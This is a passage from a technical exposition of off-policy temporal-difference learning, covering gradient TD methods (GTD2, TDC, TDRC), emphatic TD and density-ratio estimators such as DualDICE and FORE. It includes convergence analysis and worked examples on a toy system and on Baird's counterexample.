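The product of two averages over the next state creates the *double-sampling problem*. An unbiased estimate needs two independent next states from the same starting state, one for each factor. A simulator can supply both by running the same step twice, but a log usually holds only one because the same state rarely recurs in a large problem.

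Using the same next state for both factors gives the *residual-gradient* method, which Baird proposed in the 1995 paper that presented his counterexample. This method minimises the average squared TD error, which is the Bellman error plus the variance of δ, so reducing that variance distorts the predictions.

*Fast Gradient-Descent Methods for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Sutton, Maei and colleagues, 2009) gives an undiscounted, three-state example in which minimizing the squared TD error produces wrong values. State A leads to B or C with equal probability. B then ends with a reward of 1 and C with a reward of 0. The correct values of A, B and C are ½, 1 and 0, but they give a TD error of ±½ on leaving A, and so a squared error of ¼ per episode. The residual-gradient method instead settles on ¾ for B and ¼ for C, which spreads the error over two steps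 and halves the total squared error to ⅛.

A second independent sample would fix that example but not a similar one in which A is really two states with identical features, one always leading to B and the other always to C. The data look the same as before, but every transition is now deterministic, so a second sample would only repeat the first, and the Bellman error itself is smallest at ¾ and ¼. Maei (2011), in *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning Algorithms*, regards this as the more fundamental of the method's two problems.

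### Two objectives that a log can support

Averaging over the whole log before squaring avoids both problems. The *norm of the expected update* is

NEU(θ) = ‖E[ρδφ]‖² = ‖b − Aθ‖².

*A Convergent O(n) Temporal-difference Algorithm for Off-policy Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Sutton, Maei and Szepesvári, 2008) introduced gradient TD (GTD), the first method of this family. GTD is derived from the squared norm of the expected TD update, an objective that is zero exactly where the expected update is zero.

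The *projected Bellman error* (PBE) has a clearer geometric meaning. In the toy system at θ = 6, the average TD errors of the two states are (0.8, −0.2), but changing θ can only change the two value estimates by multiples of (1, 2). The multiple closest to the TD errors, weighting each state by its share of the data, is (0.05, 0.10). The PBE measures only this representable part of the errors.

All three objectives have their minimum at θ = 5 here, but their steepness differs greatly:

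| Objective | Value at p = 0.8 | Steps to halve the error, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman error | 0.307 (θ − 5)² | 22 |
| Norm of the expected update | 0.0178 (θ − 5)² | 390 |
| Projected Bellman error | 0.0067 (θ − 5)² | 1,040 |

The Bellman error works well as an objective on this system because the features can represent the true values and the target policy leads from each state to only one other. The projection discards about 98 per cent of the Bellman error. The difference between the last two rows means little because, with one weight, they differ only by the constant factor Σ = 2.67, which changing the step size could offset.

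### Deriving the updates

Let x be the list of average TD errors, one per state. The weights that best fit x with the features, counting states by their share of the data, are

w* = Σ⁻¹ΦᵀDx = Σ⁻¹E[ρδφ] = Σ⁻¹(b − Aθ).

The representable part of x is then Φw*. Its weighted squared size is w*ᵀΣw*, which gives

PBE(θ) = (b − Aθ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − Aθ).

This is the norm of the expected update with Σ⁻¹ in the middle. The derivative of b − Aθ with respect to θ is −A, so half of the downhill gradient is

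AᵀΣ⁻¹(b − Aθ) = E[ρ(φ − γφ′)φᵀ] × Σ⁻¹ × E[ρδφ].

One recorded step gives an unbiased sample of either the first average or the last, but using it for both would bias the product because the two samples would be correlated. Storing Σ⁻¹ also takes a lot of memory. It would have about four billion entries for a computer Go program with 63,303 weights that Sutton and colleagues tested.

Their solution is a second weight vector, w, that keeps a running estimate of everything after the first average. Since w* is the least-squares fit of the TD errors to the features, the standard regression update can learn it:

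w ← w + β(ρδ − φᵀw)φ,

with its own step size β. The remaining average can come from the current step. This gives *GTD2*:

θ ← θ + αρ(φ − γφ′)(φᵀw).

*TDC*, short for TD with gradient correction, comes from splitting the same gradient differently. Since Aᵀ = Σ − γE[ρφ′φᵀ], the Σ cancels against Σ⁻¹ in the first part, leaving

E[ρδφ] − γE[ρφ′φᵀ] w*.

The first term is the ordinary TD update, which needs no help from w. The full rule is

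θ ← θ + αρ(δφ − γφ′(φᵀw)),

with the same update for w. The original GTD has the θ update of GTD2, with w replaced by a vector u that follows u ← u + β(ρδφ − u) and so estimates E[ρδφ] without the Σ⁻¹.

The 2009 paper states these rules without importance ratios. Lim and Lee (2023), in *Backstepping Temporal Difference Learning*, write GTD2 with ρ on the γφ′ term only. The average update is the same because ρ averages 1 in every state, but unlike the version above, theirs changes θ on a Return step.

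At θ = 6 in the toy system, w settles at 0.05. The TD part of TDC then raises θ by 0.1333 per unit of step size, while the correction lowers it by 2.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. The net change is −0.0067, which is in the right direction but very small.

GTD2 also has a *saddle-point* form, which turned out to be useful for later proofs and extensions:

minimise over θ, maximise over w: 2wᵀ(b − Aθ) − wᵀΣw.

For a fixed θ, the expression reaches its maximum at w = w*, where it equals the PBE. Gradient ascent in w and gradient descent in θ give the two GTD2 updates. Replacing Σ with the identity matrix gives GTD.

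### Why these methods converge

Once w has settled, the expected change in the error θ − θ*, where θ* is the TD fixed point, is

−αAᵀΣ⁻¹A(θ − θ*)

for both GTD2 and TDC. The matrix AᵀΣ⁻¹A is positive definite whenever A is invertible. With one feature it is A²/Σ, and squaring removes the minus sign that makes TD diverge.

In practice w keeps moving, so the proofs must deal with both sets of weights together. For GTD2, Sutton and colleagues let β be any fixed positive multiple of α. Both step sizes shrink, with the sum of α infinite and the sum of α² finite, so that the weights can travel any distance but the noise dies out. The expected behaviour of the pair (w, θ) then depends on the matrix

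[−√η Σ, −A; Aᵀ, 0], where η = β/α.

The contributions of the blocks −A and Aᵀ to the real part of each eigenvalue cancel, leaving −√η times a quantity that is positive unless the w part of the eigenvector is zero. A zero w part would require a zero eigenvalue, which is impossible because A is invertible. Every eigenvalue therefore has a negative real part, and θ converges to the TD fixed point with probability 1.

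TDC needs the stronger condition that α/β shrinks to zero, so that w eventually moves fast enough relative to θ to stay close to w*. With constant step sizes in the toy system at p = 0.8, the expected TDC updates diverge if β is below about 0.05α because the correction lags too far behind the TD term, whereas GTD2 has no such threshold.

Both theorems assume that A and Σ are invertible and that the recorded steps are independent draws. In a real log, each step starts where the last one ended. Yu (2017), in *On Convergence of some Gradient-based Temporal-Differences Algorithms for Off-Policy Learning*, calls independence unrealistic for reinforcement learning and proves convergence for real off-policy trajectories. Most of those results confine the weights to a bounded region large enough to contain the solution.

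The condition on A can also fail. It always holds on-policy but not always off-policy, as Lim and Lee note in their 2025 paper on n-step TD. In the toy system it fails at p = 1/2, where the PBE is flat. *R-GTD* (Na and Lee, 2026) adds a regularising term to the objective so that it has a unique solution even when the condition fails. The term makes the algorithm stable, but it can't be used to determine that θ = 5 is the correct weight.

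### The price is speed

At p = 0.8, GTD2's error shrinks at rate A²/Σ = 0.0178/2.67 = 0.0067. With α = 0.1, each step multiplies the error by 0.99933, so halving it takes about 1,040 steps. At p = 0.55, where A is only −0.026, halving it takes about 30,000 steps. Even with on-policy data, where A = 0.4 and Σ = 4, GTD2 takes 173 steps to halve the error, while TD takes 17.

A larger α helps up to a point, but with several weights, the steepest direction limits the step size and the shallowest determines the time to convergence. Squaring A widens the gap between their slopes. If each state of the toy system has its own weight, TD reduces its fastest error component 8 times as quickly as its slowest. For GTD2, once w has settled, the ratio is about 260.

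The step sizes in the theorems can make convergence far slower. For example, α = 1/t meets the conditions on α, but the error then falls only as t^(−0.0067), so halving it takes 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, times as many steps. The method can therefore converge with probability 1 yet make no visible progress on any log that anyone could collect. Practitioners generally use constant step sizes instead.

### What the first experiments measured

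Most of the tests in the 2009 paper were on-policy. Sutton and colleagues compared GTD, GTD2, TDC and TD on three versions of a five-state random walk and on a 14-state chain, averaging over 100 runs. GTD was the slowest, GTD2 was much faster, and TDC and TD were faster still. TDC was sometimes slightly better than TD.

The Go test used a 9 × 9 board and a policy of random legal moves. The program learned from 1,000 games of self-play, and the size of the remaining expected TD update was then measured on another 1,000 games. The ranking was the same, though the differences between GTD2, TDC and TD were probably within the noise.

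TDC does well on-policy because it makes almost the same updates as TD when w starts at zero and β is small. This explanation doesn't carry over to off-policy data, where TD can diverge and TDC must then depart from it. In the toy system with α = β = 0.1, starting from θ = 6 and w = 0, the expected TDC updates first move θ in the wrong direction, to about 6.045 after eleven steps, before the correction becomes large enough to reverse it.

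The only off-policy test was the seven-state version of Baird's counterexample. Each sweep updated all the states together, with α = 0.1 for TD, and α = 0.05 and β = 0.5 for the gradient methods. Over 50 sweeps, TD diverged and all three gradient methods converged. But the graph showed the projected Bellman error, which later proved a poor guide to the accuracy of the values.

### Why TDC stalls on Baird's counterexample

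Sutton and Barto's textbook plots both the projected Bellman error and the value error for TDC on Baird's counterexample. The first falls close to zero, but the second stays above zero and its curve looks flat. Yao (2023), in *Baird Counterexample is Solved*, investigated whether TDC was converging slowly or had converged to the wrong values.

Yao set γ to 0.9 and tried many pairs of step sizes. Several pairs made the algorithm oscillate or diverge, including some with α below β. Even with the best pair, α = β = 0.01, the root-mean-square value error was above 2 after 10,000 steps. The original GTD was less sensitive to the choice of step sizes.

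Yao then tracked the TD error of each state separately. The errors for the six upper states soon reached zero, but the error for the seventh did not. Under the target policy all seven states lead to the seventh, so the upper states' values matched targets computed from an incorrect value for the seventh state.

Meanwhile w had learned to predict the TD errors almost perfectly. When φᵀw equals δ, the TDC update becomes

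θ ← θ + αδ(φ − γφ′),

which is the residual-gradient method. In the seventh state φ′ = φ, so both δ and the bracket contain a factor of 1 − γ. The squared length of that state's features is 1² + 2² = 5, and with α = 0.005 each update multiplies the error in its value by

1 − 0.005 × (1 − 0.9)² × 5 = 0.99975.

Halving the error takes about 2,770 such updates. The seventh state accounts for one recorded step in seven, so this requires roughly 19,000 steps of data. At the textbook's γ of 0.99, the same formula gives 277,000 updates. TDC was therefore converging to the right answer, but extremely slowly.

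Yao ultimately attributes the slowness to the features. Eight weights describe only seven states, so Σ and A are both singular. The PBE is therefore not well defined without a convention for inverting Σ, and the convergence theorems do not cover the field's standard test problem. But the singularity probably isn't the whole cause of the slowness. The factor (1 − γ)² comes from a state that leads back to itself, and it would be just as small if each state had its own weight. The toy system is also slow, even though its Σ is invertible.

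### Repairs

*TDRC*, or TD with regularised corrections, changes only the update of w, adding a pull towards zero:

w ← w + α[(ρδ − φᵀw)φ − κw].

Both sets of weights share one step size. At κ = 0, TDRC is the same as TDC with β = α. As κ grows, the correction shrinks and TDRC approaches TD. The usual setting is κ = 1. The extra term also makes the matrix in the w update invertible, which is consistent with Yao's finding that TDRC was much faster than TDC on Baird's counterexample.

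Moving towards TD is risky when TD diverges. TDRC needs an extra condition on its parameters to guarantee convergence (Lim and Lee, 2023), and the toy system violates it at the default κ = 1. For θ = 6, w settles at 0.1333/3.67 = 0.036 instead of 0.05. The correction is then 2.8 × 0.036 = 0.102, too small to cancel the TD term of 0.133. At α = 0.1 the error doubles about every 214 steps, more slowly than under TD but without limit. TDRC converges on this system only if κ is below 0.133. This threshold depends on the scale of the features, so multiplying them by 3 would make TDRC converge at κ = 1.

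*Momentum* adds a multiple of the previous change, m(θₜ − θₜ₋₁), to the θ update and leaves the w update alone. With constant m = 0.9, the toy system's halving time would fall from 1,040 steps to about 104, much as if α were ten times larger. In *Gradient Temporal Difference with Momentum*, Deb and Bhatnagar (2021) prove that GTD converges to the same solution when m rises towards 1, and report that it learns faster with momentum on standard problems. Their theorem for the case where all the step sizes shrink together assumes samples from the target policy's stationary distribution. But the central step of the proof seems to need only an invertible A, so the theorem may extend to off-policy data.

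*Second-order differences* do nearly the opposite. Zhu and Murray (2022), in *Gradient Descent Temporal Difference-difference Learning*, penalise large changes in the predicted values from one step to the next. This subtracts

να(φᵀθₙ − φᵀθₙ₋₁)φ

from the GTD2 update, where ν sets the strength of the penalty. The term acts as a brake. At ν = 1 and α = 0.1 it would lengthen the toy system's halving time to about 1,320 steps, so any gain has to come from damping oscillations and permitting larger steps.

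The experiments tuned α separately for each method. The new method learned much faster than GTD2 and TDC on random walks of 10 to 40 states and on chains with 20 to 100 features, and its lead grew with the size of the problem. It roughly matched TDRC and TD. On Baird's counterexample, its value error went to zero, while the errors of GTD2, TDC and TDRC did not, and TDRC became unstable when the number of states rose from 7 to 20.

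Yao attributes the remaining error of the other methods to slow convergence, which fits better than Zhu and Murray's explanation, the limits of linear approximation. Those limits can't be the cause, because setting every weight to zero represents the true values exactly.

*Single-time-scale* designs remove the need to tune two step sizes separately. GTD2 in saddle-point form already allows this. Lim and Lee use control theory to derive another such method, backstepping TD. They first design a stable continuous-time system that converges to the TD fixed point, then turn it into an update rule.

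Another approach is to drop w. The gradient of the norm of the expected update is Aᵀ(b − Aθ), a product of two averages over the whole log, and two steps drawn independently from the log give an unbiased estimate of it. The double-sampling problem doesn't arise, because the two steps need not start in the same state. Yao's Impression GTD minimises this norm with a buffer of stored steps, small batches and one step size. On Baird's counterexample, with batches of ten, it reduced the value error to near zero much faster than GTD, TDC or TDRC. The approach suits off-policy evaluation well because the log is already stored.

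Few people had adopted any of these methods by 2022, when Zhu and Murray wrote that slow convergence had kept stable off-policy methods out of common use.

### Neural networks

With a neural network, the functions the weights can represent form a curved surface, so projecting onto it is no longer a simple matrix operation. The first nonlinear version of these methods, from 2009, treated the surface as locally flat and needed second derivatives of the network. *Convergent NMPC-based Reinforcement Learning Using Deep Expected Sarsa and Nonlinear Temporal Difference* (2025) makes a similar local approximation in a control problem, using the gradient of the value function in place of the features.

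A more recent approach starts from the saddle-point form. Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, build on an objective that Patterson and colleagues introduced in 2022. For any number x, x² is the maximum over h of 2xh − h². Applying this to the average TD error δ̄(s) of each state gives

max over h: Σₛ d(s) [2δ̄(s)h(s) − h(s)²].

This objective is the Bellman error if h can be any function, and the PBE if h must be linear in the features. A second network can therefore replace w, with h(s) in place of φᵀw and the gradient of the value network in place of φ. The updates require no second derivatives. The more functions the second network can represent, the closer the objective comes to the Bellman error, including its weakness when different states look alike.

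Convergence guarantees are weaker for nonlinear function approximation than for linear. Elelimy and colleagues expect nonlinear GTD2 to reach a local optimum, but know of no convergence proof for nonlinear TDC, which performed better in their tests. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) extends TDC to a two-layer network and also reports finding no earlier convergence analysis for that case.

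### Eligibility traces

One-step methods pass information about a reward back only one state at a time. *Eligibility traces* speed this up by keeping a fading sum of past gradients, so that each new TD error also adjusts the predictions for earlier states. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how quickly the sum fades. At λ = 0 the sum includes only the current state's gradient, and at λ = 1 the method in effect uses complete returns. Elelimy and colleagues derive versions of GTD2, TDC and TDRC with traces. For GTD2, they prove that the total update over an episode equals that of a method that delays each update until the later rewards are available, provided the weights stay fixed during the episode.

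In off-policy learning, each step multiplies the trace by γλρ, so the trace again contains a product of importance ratios. In the toy system, a Stay has probability 0.2 and multiplies the trace by 0.9 × 5 × λ = 4.5λ. The variance of the trace is therefore infinite once 0.2 × (4.5λ)² reaches 1, at λ of about 0.5. Yu's convergence results cover a scheme that keeps the traces bounded by adjusting λ based on recent history. Elelimy and colleagues give the off-policy formulas but recommend on-policy trajectories because the variance hurts performance.

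### Results in deep reinforcement learning

Elelimy and colleagues' experiments are about learning to act. PPO, a widely used algorithm, improves a policy with the help of a value network trained by semi-gradient updates. They replaced those updates with TDRC(λ), the version of TDRC with traces, and called the result Gradient PPO. On four simulated robots from the MuJoCo benchmark, with 30 runs each, Gradient PPO clearly beat PPO on two and matched it on the other two. They had tuned the learning rates and λ for Gradient PPO but left PPO at its usual defaults, which may account for some of the lead. Using TDC or GTD2 instead of TDRC made the results much worse.

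They also built QRC(λ), which learns action values from each observation as it arrives, without storing past ones. It outperformed two semi-gradient methods, Q(λ) and StreamQ, on all five games of MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games.

A follow-up, *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy and White, 2026), makes the advantage of gradient corrections look less certain. It introduces an optimiser, FSD, that takes smaller steps for weights with a large effect on the network's output. On all seven MuJoCo tasks tested, again with 30 runs, the semi-gradient method AC(λ) did as well as or better than its gradient-corrected counterpart, ARC(λ). On MinAtar, Q(λ) and QRC(λ) performed about equally once both used FSD. Elelimy and White suggest that the optimiser may have closed the earlier gap.

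Like the Atari results for DQN, these scores measure how well agents perform while they keep collecting data, so they don't show how accurate either kind of method would be on a fixed log.

Elelimy and White also prove that, in linear TD, giving each state its own step size inside the trace has the same effect on the fixed point as changing the distribution of states in the data. In the toy system at p = 0.8, making the step size in state 2 more than 1.6 times that in state 1 would turn A positive, and TD(0) would converge without gradient correction.

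## Reweighting the data: emphatic updates and density ratios

TD(0) diverges on the toy system because state 2 has too little weight in the logged data. One remedy is to multiply the TD update by a weight that restores the balance between states, whereas gradient methods correct the direction of the update.

The most direct weight is the product of all the importance ratios since the log began, which Precup, Sutton and Dasgupta used in a TD method in 2001. On average, this weighting restores the target policy's state distribution, so the on-policy stability proof applies again, but it has the variance of trajectory importance sampling. In a toy log that starts in state 2, the product falls to 0 at the first Return, after 1.25 steps on average, and every later step gets zero weight. Sutton and colleagues report that researchers eventually abandoned the approach for gradient TD.

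### Emphatic TD

*Emphatic TD* aims at a less ambitious set of weights. Imagine that at every recorded step the system could switch to the target policy π and follow it from there, with discounting ending the excursion at a rate of 1 − γ per step. Emphatic TD weights each state by how often these imaginary excursions would visit it. It keeps track of them with a single number, the *follow-on trace*:

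Fₜ = 1 + γρₜ₋₁Fₜ₋₁, starting from F₀ = 1.

The 1 stands for the excursion that begins now. The second term carries forward the excursions that began earlier, discounted by γ and scaled by how much more likely π was than μ to take the last action. The update is TD(0) with one extra factor:

θ ← θ + αFₜρₜδₜφₜ.

Emphatic TD has one set of weights to learn and one step size to choose, while GTD2 and TDC have two of each. Sutton and colleagues also motivate the method by arguing that, because an update to one state relies on the prediction for the next, the next state should be updated in proportion to that reliance.

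The proof of stability reuses the row-and-column check from the on-policy case. Let f(s) be the share of the data in state s multiplied by the average of F there. F depends only on the past. Given the current state, ρδφ depends only on the current action and its outcome, so the two are independent and f simply takes the place of the state shares d:

A = ΦᵀK_fΦ, where K_f = diag(f)(I − γP).

Averaging the recursion for F over the log gives

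fᵀ = dᵀ + γfᵀP, and therefore fᵀ(I − γP) = dᵀ.

The left-hand side of the last equation lists the column sums of K_f, which equal the state shares in the log and are all positive. The row sums are (1 − γ)f(s), also positive, and the off-diagonal entries are zero or negative as before. So K_f is positive definite, and so is A if no feature is redundant. The proof requires the two policies to overlap and the average of F in each state to exist, but it doesn't otherwise limit how much the policies differ.

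In the toy system at p = 0.8, π never enters state 1, so f(1) = 4/9. For state 2, f(2) = 5/9 + 0.9 × 4/9 + 0.9 × f(2), which gives 9.56. The TD matrix becomes

A = 4/9 × (−0.8) + 9.56 × 0.4 = +3.47,

compared with −0.133 for plain TD. Since b is now 17.33, the fixed point is still θ = 5. The weights f add up to 10, so a fair comparison with the on-policy value of +0.4 divides A by 10, giving 0.347. On average, then, emphatic TD recovers almost all the stability of on-policy learning.

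Sutton and colleagues prove the same result for a more general version with eligibility traces, in which the analyst can replace the 1 in the trace with any positive *interest* in a state. When the features can't fit every state well, the analyst can use interest to set where accuracy matters most.

### The trace has infinite variance

F is always 1 in state 1, because the system gets there only by a Return, which has ρ = 0. On arrival in state 2, F is 1.9. Each Stay then multiplies F by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and adds 1, so its next values are 9.55, 44, 199, 896 and 4,033. The average of (γρ)² in state 2 is 4.05, the same growth factor as in per-decision importance sampling. Because this factor is not below 1, the mean square of F is infinite.

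The average of F in state 2 is finite, at 17.2, but more than half of it comes from steps that follow at least six Stays in a row. Only about one in 28,000 logged steps is of this kind, so a log of a thousand steps would usually contain none.

This makes the value of A less reassuring. At α = 0.1, the expected update removes about a third of the error at every step, but in an actual log the third Stay in a row multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1 × 44 × 5 × 0.4 = −7.8, and the fourth by −39. The logarithm of the error's size rises by an average of 0.002 per visit to state 2, so almost every run eventually diverges, with the error doubling about every 750 steps. At α = 0.001 a typical run converges, but it takes about 720 steps to halve the error, compared with 200 for the expected update.

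Sutton and colleagues saw similar behaviour in 50 runs on their own two-state system, where the ratio is 2 and the corresponding average is 1.62. With α = 0.001, most runs of emphatic TD soon approached the correct value, but a few made very large jumps away from it before returning. Plain off-policy TD diverged in all 50 runs. In a variant where excursions ended after reaching the second state, the trace stayed bounded and emphatic TD converged reliably.

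With shrinking step sizes, an algorithm can converge with probability 1 despite infinite variance, as Yu proved for emphatic TD. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2025) gives a more general stability theorem for learning from a single trajectory, which allows noise with an infinite second moment. For off-policy traces, the theorem covers step sizes that shrink as 1/t. Covering step sizes that shrink more slowly, such as t^(−0.6), would require a sharper result on how quickly averages over the log converge, and the paper leaves open whether that result holds.

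### Limiting the trace

The simplest remedy is to limit how large F can grow. *Clipping* caps F at a fixed maximum. *Truncated Emphatic Temporal Difference Methods for Prediction and Control* (2021) uses *truncation*, which computes F from only the last n steps, as if F had been 0 before them. This bounds the variance for any fixed n, but the algorithm has to store the last n ratios.

Both remedies change the relative weights of the states. In the toy system, this doesn't move the fixed point, because at θ = 5 the average TD error is zero in each state. If the features can't represent the true values, however, the fixed point is a compromise between states and depends on the weights. For example, if the reward for leaving state 1 were −2 instead of −4, the true values would be 7 and 10, which no multiple of (1, 2) can match.

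| Steps kept, n | Largest possible F | A | Predicted value of state 2 if leaving state 1 costs 2 (true value 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain TD) | 1 | −0.133 | diverges |
| 1 | 5.5 | +0.227 | 17.8 |
| 2 | 25.75 | +0.551 | 13.2 |
| 5 | 2,372 | +1.34 | 11.3 |
| no limit | unbounded | +3.47 | 10.5 |

One step of memory is enough for stability here but leaves the prediction 78 per cent too high. Reducing that error to 13 per cent requires occasional weights above 2,000. Clipping F at 10 gives A = +0.41 and a prediction of 14.3.

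Sutton and colleagues suggest several other ways to control the variance. One is to redefine the target policy so that it copies the behaviour policy whenever the trace exceeds a threshold. This makes learning easier by changing the policy being evaluated, which is rarely acceptable when the purpose is to evaluate a particular one.

### From traces to density ratios

Only the average of F in each state affects the expected update, so an obvious improvement is to learn that average and discard the fluctuations around it. The average can be expressed using the *discounted occupancy* of π, which is the share of time π would spend in each state, counting step t from a chosen starting point with weight (1 − γ)γᵗ. The *density ratio* ω(s) is this occupancy divided by the share of the data in s. If excursions start from the data's distribution, the average of F in state s is exactly ω(s)/(1 − γ).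 In the toy system, the averages of 1 and 17.2 correspond to density ratios of 0.1 and 1.72.

The ratio can also refer to state-action pairs, in which case it corrects both distribution shifts at once and evaluates the policy without any value function. Averaging ω(s,a) × r over the log gives (1 − γ) times the target policy's value. Suppose the toy system starts in state 1. Under π it spends a discounted 0.1 of its time there and 0.9 in state 2 choosing Stay. These two pairs make up 4/9 and 1/9 of the log, so their ratios are 0.225 and 8.1, while the ratio for Return is 0. The weighted average reward is

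4/9 × 0.225 × (−4) + 1/9 × 8.1 × 1 = 0.5,

which is 0.1 times the correct value of 5. No weight exceeds 8.1, however long the log. With these exact ratios, a thousand-step log would give the value of state 1 with a standard error of about 0.9.

The difficulty is to find ω without data from π. The occupancy must satisfy a *balance equation*, which says that the weight on each pair equals what starts there plus what flows in from the previous step. Write X for a recorded state-action pair, X₀ for a starting pair under π, and X⁺ for the next state with an action drawn from π. For every function g of a pair,

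E[ω(X)(g(X) − γg(X⁺))] = (1 − γ)E[g(X₀)],

where the average on the left is over the log. Every quantity except ω is available from single recorded steps, and μ doesn't appear, so the doctors' treatment probabilities would not have to be estimated.

COP-TD, a method from 2017, bootstraps backwards to solve this equation, moving each state's ratio towards one computed from the state before it. But *AVG-DICE* (Che, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that COP-TD has no convergence guarantee and that it runs into the double-sampling problem in reverse, since it needs an average over the possible previous states.

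### Minimax weight learning and the DICE family

*Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) takes candidate ratios from one class of functions and test functions g, called *critics*, from another. It chooses the ratio whose worst violation of the balance equation, over all the critics, is smallest. The 2018 paper *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* used a similar method for states alone, but that method required knowing μ.

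A perfect ratio isn't always necessary. Let q be the true value function for state-action pairs. The average of q(X) − γq(X⁺) from a given pair is just the expected reward, so putting g = q into the balance equation gives

E[ω(X)r] = (1 − γ)E[q(X₀)],

and the right-hand side is what the analyst wants. Any ω that passes this one test gives the correct value, even if it is wrong as a ratio. The method therefore works if the critics include q.

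*Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (2023) notes that the inner maximisation is unnecessary when the ratios and the critics are linear in the same features. In the toy system, let ω(s) = ηφ(s) and use φ as the only critic. The balance equation reduces to ηA = 0.1, so η = −0.75, and the estimated ratios for states 1 and 2 are −0.75 and −1.5. A ratio can't be negative, and the true ones are 0.225 and 1.62. Yet the estimated value, ηb/(1 − γ) = −0.75 × (−0.667)/0.1 = 5, is correct because the critics include the true value function. If the reward for leaving state 1 is −2 instead of −4, the critics no longer include the true value function, and the same weights give −1.67 when the true value is 7.

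In the linear case, then, minimax weight learning is another way of solving Aθ = b, and it inherits that equation's weaknesses. (The mean square of the linear weight reappears as the coverage parameter C in bounds on the error with finite data.)

To guarantee the ratio itself, the theory also assumes that the true ratio is among the candidates and that the critics can represent the whole pattern of violations each candidate produces. The second assumption resembles Bellman completeness, and *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) describes it as potentially quite restrictive. A larger critic class makes this assumption more plausible but also picks up more spurious violations in a finite log.

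The *DICE* methods (for distribution correction estimation) reach the same balance equation by optimisation. *DualDICE* (2019) minimises, over functions g,

½E[(g(X) − γE[g(X⁺) | X])²] − (1 − γ)E[g(X₀)].

Setting the derivative to zero gives the balance equation with g(X) − γE[g(X⁺) | X] in place of ω, so this expression equals the ratio at the minimum. The objective squares an average over next states, so estimating it directly would again require double sampling. DualDICE avoids this as the nonlinear gradient methods do, by writing the square as a maximum over a second function. The drawback is that training becomes a saddle-point problem, in which one network minimizes the objective and the other maximizes it.

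Later methods in the family are meant to make that problem easier to solve. According to Che and colleagues, GenDICE is more stable than DualDICE at high discount factors but loses the convex-concave structure that makes a saddle point easy to find. GradientDICE restores that structure and converges with linear functions. SR-DICE first learns a representation of which states follow which, then fits the ratio by something close to ordinary regression. This requires extra training, which introduces its own errors.

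### How the ratio methods compare with TD

Che and colleagues tested several of these methods against off-policy TD on classic control problems and simulated MuJoCo robots. The logs held 4,000 steps in trajectories of 100 steps, and the experiments used γ = 0.95 and ten random seeds. For problems with discrete actions, the behaviour policy was the target policy mixed with 30 per cent random actions. For the robots, the behaviour policy had twice the target policy's variance.

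Most existing ratio methods, including COP-TD and BestDICE, were less accurate than off-policy TD, and only SR-DICE was comparable. This confirmed the original SR-DICE experiments, in which SR-DICE did better than other ratio estimators but worse than deep off-policy TD.

Che and colleagues' new method, AVG-DICE, was the most accurate on most tasks and comparable to the other methods on the Hopper robot and CartPole. It fits a regression to the discounted products of importance ratios leading up to each visit to a state, instead of using the balance equation. The comparison favours AVG-DICE somewhat, because they tuned it for this setting but ran the competing ratio estimators with their published settings. When they changed the discount factor without retuning, AVG-DICE did worse than both TD and SR-DICE.

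The shift in these tests was also mild. With 30 per cent random actions, no single importance ratio can exceed 1/0.7, or 1.43, compared with 5 in the toy system. AVG-DICE's regression targets are products of ratios, and on the toy system their mean square would grow by the same factor of 4.05 per Stay, so its good results probably wouldn't carry over to logs like the toy system's. TD's strong results are also weak evidence of how it would do under larger shifts, where it may diverge. The tests do show that correcting the state distribution can add more error than it removes when the original mismatch is small.

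### Fitting the ratio one step at a time

Van der Laan and Kallus propose a method that avoids the contest with critics, called *fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation* (FORE). It starts by giving every recorded pair a weight of 1. The target in each round is the occupancy that would result if a fraction 1 − γ of the system restarted and the rest, distributed according to the current weights, took one more step under π. FORE then fits a new ratio to this target with a standard supervised-learning method.

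Each exact round reduces the distance to the true ratio by at least a factor of γ, measured by *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The fitting step minimises the same kind of divergence, so it can't undo the progress. The two steps don't match in value-based methods, whose updates contract in a norm based on the target policy's distribution while the fit uses the data's distribution. Because FORE's steps do match, it needs only the assumption that the true ratio is in the class being fitted (or close to it), with no condition on the intermediate rounds.

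In the toy system, a single exact round gives the correct occupancy, since π moves everything into state 2 and Stays there. But the theory doesn't quite apply, because it requires the true ratio to be positive throughout the data, and the ratio for Return is 0. An analyst would have to remove the Returns first. The finite-sample guarantee also assumes that steps are drawn independently and that the fitted ratios are bounded.

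FORE still can't recover data missing from the log. When coverage is incomplete, a modified version counts only the rewards that π would collect before its first unrecorded state-action pair. If rewards are never negative, this gives a lower bound on the value. At p = 1 the toy log contains no Stay, so the count ends after one step. If we add 4 to every reward to make them non-negative and subtract the extra 40 afterwards, we get a lower bound of −40 for a state whose true value is 5, which is no better than assuming the worst possible reward forever.

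### Doubly robust estimation

An analyst who has both an estimated value function v̂ and an estimated state ratio ω̂ can use each to correct the other. The *doubly robust* estimate of (1 − γ) times the value from a starting state s₀ is

(1 − γ)v̂(s₀) + average over the log of ω̂(s)ρδ,

where δ is the TD error of v̂. Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, write δ with an action value in place of v̂(s), which gives the same average. The objective that *On the Convergence Rate of Off-Policy Policy Optimization Methods with Density-Ratio Correction* (2021) uses to learn a value and a ratio together has this form as well, plus penalties that keep the two functions from growing too large.

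If v̂ is correct, the average TD error under π is zero in every state, so the second term vanishes on average whatever ω̂ is. If ω̂ is correct, the balance equation cancels every appearance of v̂ and leaves the reweighted rewards. When neither is correct, subtracting the case with the true ratio shows that the bias is

Σₛ d(s) × (ω̂(s) − ω(s)) × δ̄(s),

where δ̄(s) is the average TD error in s. The first bracket is the error in the ratio, and δ̄ is zero when v̂ has no error, so the bias depends on the product of the two errors.

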